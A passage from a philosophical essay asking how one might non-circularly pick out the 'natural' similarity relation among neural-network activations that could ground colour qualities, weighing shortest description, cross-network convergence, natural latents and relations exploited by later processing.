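A trained network has one particular set of weights, so one could reply that the distances between its activations are as real as the distances between coins on a table. Yao and colleagues accept that these distances are facts about the trained network, but they think anyone drawing a more general conclusion has to show that the distances stay the same across training runs. Kornblith and colleagues found similar Euclidean distances, which is evidence of this kind. Oskin's unrelated frames don't contradict this evidence, because two networks can have the same distances between activations even when their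 axes differ.

How much this reply helps depends on what the structuralist thinks determines qualities. If the physical details of a system determine them, multiplying a unit's activation by 4 might change them, just as a change in the woman's cortex might change her qualities without affecting what she does. Computational functionalists can't say this unless they count the factor of 4 as part of the computation, which would be hard to defend because the next weight cancels it. If we assume computational functionalism, an indicator should therefore not rely on Euclidean distance at any point in a network where such rescaling is possible.

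Lewis's measure of naturalness favours the axes of individual units whether or not they matter to what the network does. A computer stores a unit's activation at one place in memory, so "the first number is greater than 2" has a short definition, while a direction oblique to all 768 axes needs a formula with 768 weights. This difference in length comes from how the computer stores the numbers. In the residual stream of Oskin's models, the oblique direction could serve just as well, and another training run might have put the same content there.

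An axis can be relevant to similarity even if engineers put it there, just as the four coins touched one another even though someone had pushed them into a square. Its relevance depends on whether it affects what happens next in the network. When a ReLU acts on each unit separately, each unit's axis does affect this, because the unit passes something on only if the sum along that axis is positive. If engineers could have chosen any other axes without affecting performance, there is no good reason to let those axes determine similarity.

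The scale along an axis can also make a difference, but mainly during training. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a and the next weight multiplies the result by w. For an input of 1, the output is 1 both when a = 1 and w = 1 and when a = 4 and w = ¼. For the same error and a small learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to a² + w², which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the rescaled version initially learns about eight times as fast. A structuralist who counts dispositions to learn among the effects of a sensory state could therefore treat the two versions as different. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the factor of 4 no longer affects what the network does.

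## Tests for a non-circular definition of naturalness in networks

In each layer of a network, the distance between colours can be measured in several ways, and different measures can order the same colours differently. A structuralist who wants to say which colours are similar for the network has to pick one measure as natural, and has to justify that choice without already assuming which colours are similar for the network.

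### Three ways to assume the answer

The most tempting mistake is to choose a metric because it reproduces human similarity judgments. Suppose a researcher tries four measures at each of 50 layers, which gives 200 results. There are three possible ways to arrange four hues in a ring. Even if each result were one of these picked at random, about 67 would match the human ring, so she would learn nothing about the network from finding it.

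A study of language models shows how to avoid this mistake and where it could return. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red–green colour blindness to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. The pairs were drawn from 93 colours. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, the same pairs as the six-character hexadecimal codes used in web design, and asked for ratings on the same scale. As a baseline, they calculated the distances between the colours in two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB.

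The researchers correlated the sets of ratings pair by pair, with the colours labelled. They also used the matching method that Hendren and colleagues want to borrow, which ignores the labels. It takes two tables of differences, D and D′, and looks for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where Γᵢₖ is the strength of the match between colour i in one table and colour k in the other. In words, if i goes with k and j goes with l, the difference between i and j should be about the same as the difference between k and l. The researchers ran the search 500 times and kept the matching with the smallest total. Only then did they use the labels to count how many colours it had paired with themselves. By chance, one colour in 93 would be right.

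| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's result is impressive, and it isn't circular, because the researchers decided in advance to use the ratings rather than searching for a relation that would fit. But the study compares judgments, not activations. The prompt told the models that people had described the colours by their codes, and a model could have learned to answer such questions from what people write about colour. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's activations, and they say it remains unclear whether it represents colours internally as people do. The test would be circular if someone with access searched the layers for the distance that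 best matched the human table and called that distance natural because it matched.

The last row of the table gives another reason not to choose a metric this way. Colour-blind people see colours, but their ratings do not align with other people's. If we searched a colour-blind man's brain for whatever relation best reproduced typical judgments, we might well find a close match, and we would then attribute the wrong qualities to him.

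Calling a relation natural because we can express it briefly in our analytic vocabulary is also circular. Researchers' software usually computes cosine similarity with a single command, while the metric pulled back from the outputs takes many lines of code. But a programmer could add a single command for the pulled-back metric without changing anything about the network.

Finally, we could define a natural relation as one that is relevant to experience. This definition may be correct, but we could apply it only if we already knew whether the network has experiences and which relations matter to them. The woman with the cards can tell us which hues look alike to her, but if we take a network's reports in the same way, we assume that they describe experiences.

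### Five tests

A definition that avoids these mistakes should pass five tests:

1. It does not mention the target qualities, human judgments of them, or experience.
2. Changes to the network's internal numbers that preserve its function leave the relation alone.
3. It selects one relation, or a narrow family of similar ones.
4. The claim that the selected relation has the structure of the colours can turn out to be false, for instance of an untrained network.
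5. The relation explains something that the system does.

An untrained network is a useful control because it has as many activations as a trained one but has learned nothing. It can still show a colour space, however. A layer with many random weights roughly preserves the relative distances between its inputs, so if the inputs are RGB coordinates, it will place orange nearer to red than to blue. So when a trained network shows the same pattern, researchers have to check that the pattern did not come from the inputs.

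### Maps that fit any network

If a definition of naturalness allows too many ways of reading a layer, a network can meet it whatever the facts about that layer are. When a layer has more units than there are colours, some linear map will usually fit any arrangement of the colours. Testing more colours solves this problem for linear maps but not for nonlinear ones, because in two or more dimensions a smooth, invertible map can move any finite set of distinct points to any other distinct positions.

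Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem with claims about which algorithm a network implements. One of their tasks uses short texts about two people, say Juana and Kristi. Kristi gives something to somebody, and the network has to supply the name "Juana". A simple algorithm for this first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks a name accordingly. To find out whether a network works this way, researchers take three steps:

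1. They apply an invertible map to a layer's activation and set aside part of the result for the variable "ABAB or ABBA".
2. They replace that part with the corresponding part from another text, then undo the map.
3. They run the rest of the network and check whether it gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The researchers train the map to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if any map is allowed. One assumption is that the network never gives two inputs the same activation. The map can then handle each activation separately, like a lookup table, and send each altered activation to one that produces the required output.

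The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments show that a match is possible even when it can't. Under a nonlinear map, language models with random weights agreed with the algorithm 100 per cent of the time. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave almost perfect agreement at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to this only for the fully trained model. The nonlinear map did badly when it was trained on some names and tested on others. Requiring a map to work on new examples is therefore a useful safeguard, although nonlinear maps sometimes pass a weaker check with new texts but familiar names.

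It is hard to say what would justify responding to these results by allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction appealing but admit that they cannot give a formal argument for it. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself did, so even a linear map may add something that the network lacks.

The best justification I can find in how networks work is that each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer.

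A single unit can pick up a linear quantity in one step, whereas the network may never use a quantity that takes an eight-layer map to extract. This reason for favouring linear quantities can be stated without reference to colours, but linearity is only a rough guide to what a network uses, because a network can leave a linear quantity unused and its later layers can extract nonlinear ones.

It also matters which linear maps we allow. The study allowed only rotations and reflections, but after we rescale a unit, a reading that used to need only a rotation may also need a stretch. The restriction therefore fails the test of function-preserving changes.

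### Shortest description

Contrived maps tend to be complicated, so one could instead prefer the map with the shortest description, much as Lewis measured naturalness by the length of a definition. The experiments on names give this some support, because simpler maps became good enough as training went on. A limit on complexity could therefore separate a trained network from an untrained one. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

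With few colours, the shortest description may be a bare list of their coordinates, which is the description we wanted to exclude. A linear map from 768 units to three colour coordinates has 768 × 3 = 2,304 weights, while a list of the coordinates of 93 colours has only 93 × 3 = 279 numbers. If we write all the numbers to the same precision, the linear map is shorter only when there are more than 768 colours.

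Even with enough colours, Euclidean distance counts as more natural than the pulled-back metric if we judge by length, because its formula leaves out the later weights. For the same reason, Euclidean distance changes when we rescale a unit. A short formula is also no evidence that the network uses the relation.

### Convergence across separately trained networks

A structuralist could define the natural relations as those that capable networks converge on. A relation that appears in many separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as assuming an ideal space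 that reflects the true statistical structure of the world.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Some measures score wide layers higher even when the activations are random. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded what shuffling usually produced.

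Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. With similarity measured by linear centred kernel alignment, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, which would be about 1 per cent for unrelated networks. On this measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

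*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two questions: whether a measure covers small neighbourhoods or the whole space, and whether it uses links or distances. To compare links across the whole space, the paper uses a minimum spanning tree. To build one, we link the two closest items, then the next closest pair that is not yet connected even indirectly, and continue until everything is connected. Networks increasingly agreed on the links of this tree as well as on nearest neighbours.

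The researchers then gave each shared link less weight if the two networks disagreed about its length. If d and d′ are the two lengths, after adjusting for overall scale, the weight is

exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 1 per cent, the weight is 0.99 for τ = 1, 0.37 for τ = 0.01 and practically zero for τ = 0.0001. As the requirement became stricter, agreement fell and depended less on how capable the models were. The strictest setting shows little by itself, since two people's ratings of the same colours would probably fail it too. But the result fits the finding that distances converge less than neighbours do.

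Agreement about neighbours is useful to a structuralist but incomplete. It could establish that four hues form a ring, but not that some neighbours are closer than others, and he may need those differences to tell red from green by position alone. The spanning tree can't establish even the ring, because a tree has no loops. For example, four coins in a row and four coins in a square can have the same tree.

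Untrained networks are also a problem for this proposal. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864 on centred kernel alignment, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the agreement between similar networks may therefore come from their shared design. Shared design is less likely to explain the agreement between vision and language models, because an untrained network's response to a picture should have little in common with another's response to the caption.

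*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. A structuralist about qualities could accept that, since he doesn't need networks to mirror reality. But he does need a way to deal with rescaling, because neighbours depend on distances, and rescaling a unit can change those distances. Convergence may show that training rarely produces the rescaled versions, but it doesn't rule them out. Many networks could also share a relation without any of them using it.

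### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents who make the same predictions are bound to have corresponding concepts. Each agent explains its observations by a latent, a variable that it doesn't observe directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, one observation tells us nothing more about the other.
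- Redundancy: each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent.

We can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of it. Suppose two patches of a coloured card vary only through random noise that is independent between them. If each patch reveals the hue, the hue is a natural latent. Now suppose a flickering lamp brightens and darkens both patches together. The hue no longer meets the mediation condition, because a bright first patch makes a bright second patch more likely even when we know the hue.

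The central theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. Suppose we knew the first latent but were still unsure of the second. We could then learn the second latent from one patch, and we would learn something about the other patch as well, because that patch also determines the second latent. But mediation rules this out. So any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. The theorem also has an approximate version, which matters because exact natural latents are rare.

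This guarantees that agents can translate each other's concepts, but it doesn't order them. If one agent numbers red, yellow, green and blue as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another numbers them 1, 3, 2 and 4, both numberings are natural latents. The conditions determine when two cards have the same hue, but not which hues are close, so all three ways of arranging the four hues in a ring remain possible.

We can't recover the distances between hues from how easily one could be mistaken for another if each patch determines the hue exactly. Nobody who sees a patch need then ever confuse two hues, so every pair comes out equally different. In the approximate version some confusions remain, but the similarities would then come from how far the hues fall short of being a natural latent.

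The proposal does well in other respects. The definition refers to observations and probabilities, so rescaling a unit doesn't affect it, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The definition doesn't settle whether a particular network represents a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel to represent one, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

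### Relations that later processing exploits

The philosopher Nicholas Shea asks whether a system uses a relation among its internal states. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, apply his ideas to quality spaces. They argue that a relation in the brain can underlie a quality space only if differences in the relation systematically affect later processing, and later processing uses those differences.

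This excludes the four patches of cortex that happen to lie in a square. If a surgeon moved the cells but kept all their connections, later processing would be the same, so their positions don't matter. It also excludes some relations that carry information. A honeybee's dance has more wiggles the farther away the nectar is, so similar dances stand for similar distances. But bees respond to each dance separately, without comparing dances, so they don't use the similarity between them.

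The same can happen with colours. Suppose three units respond to red with (1, 0.8, 0.1), to orange with (0.7, 1, 0.2) and to blue with (0.1, 0.2, 1). Red is at distance 0.37 from orange and 1.29 from blue. If the next stage receives only the strongest response, its inputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every two colours are 1.41 apart. An experimenter who records from the three units will find that red is similar to orange, but later stages cannot use this similarity. Paßler and Doerig note that some researchers have proposed such a winner-takes-all mechanism for human colour processing.

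An exploited relation passes the test of function-preserving changes, because a factor that the next weight cancels has no effect on later processing. The definition also doesn't mention colours. But researchers have to decide which behaviour to explain, and if they choose one because it yields the human ring, they again choose a relation by its results. Paßler and Doerig use reports of similarity, which is reasonable for people. For a network, it would be safer to choose a behaviour, such as which colours it confuses when sorting pictures of fruit, before looking at the relation.

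The definition may select more than one relation, since different parts of a system can use the same states differently. In one of Shea's examples, a firefly's flash signals a mate to other fireflies and a meal to predators. The same applies to whole spaces, so two dimensions of activity could serve as red–green and yellow–blue in one part of a brain and as pleasantness and arousal in another. Paßler and Doerig conclude that we can't tell what a space represents without knowing what it is connected to.

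Even in an untrained network, later layers respond to differences between activations, so some relation always influences the output. To exclude such cases, we can require that the relation not only have effects but also help the network do something it would otherwise do worse. For example, a trained network exploits the similarity between red and orange if removing that similarity makes it worse at sorting fruit. An untrained network fails this requirement if it sorts at chance whatever we remove.

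The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Avoids mentioning the qualities | Survives function-preserving changes | Selects one relation | Can fail | Explains what the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | yes | no | only in a fixed vocabulary | yes, if we choose the relation before checking its structure | no |
| Convergence | yes | no, as usually measured | neighbours more than distances | yes, after correcting for chance and shared design | no |
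| Natural latents | yes | yes | no, only sameness of hue | yes | only if the system uses the latent |
| Exploited relations | yes, if we choose the behaviour first | yes | one for each use | yes, if use must improve performance | yes |

### Does naturalness add anything to causal role?

Exploited relations do best, but a critic can object that an account based on them is no longer about naturalness. If a relation is privileged because later processing uses it, then its causal role privileges it, and calling it natural adds nothing. The structuralist could drop the word and define similarity as whatever relation plays that role. The objection is serious because the proposals that don't rely on use also fail to explain what the system does.

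A structuralist can reply that, above the level of physics, naturalness is nothing more than causal role. Schaffer counted some higher-level properties as natural because they explain similarity, causation and laws at their own level. If a relation among activations is natural because it explains these things, we should not expect its naturalness to contribute anything extra. The relation would still be natural, just as gases still have a temperature even though it is the average energy of their molecules' motion.

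I think this reply is right, but it costs the structuralist something.

If being used by a system makes a relation natural, naturalness can no longer break ties between relations that the system uses. In the woman whose firing cells explain her matching and whose rhythm explains her memory errors, both relations are used, so both are natural. The structuralist also has to accept Psillos's point that structure alone is not enough, because whether later processing uses a relation is a causal fact.

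In a network, a relation's causal role can serve most of the purposes that naturalness was meant to serve. Suppose a contrived relation agrees with the one the network uses on every activation the network has produced, but differs on others. In a brain, it might be impossible to tell the two relations apart. In a network, researchers can set a layer to an activation on which they differ, run the later layers, and see which relation predicts the result. They can then reject the contrived relation without a separate ranking of relations by naturalness.

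Structuralists who define similarity by a network's outputs still need to decide which differences in output count. If words were close when they had the same number of letters, "red" would be nearer to "sky" than to "orange", and a metric pulled back from the outputs would reproduce this absurd result in every layer. Choosing a sensible measure of outputs therefore again means preferring some relations to others. But people can observe outputs and point to them, so structuralists can say which relation between outputs they mean.
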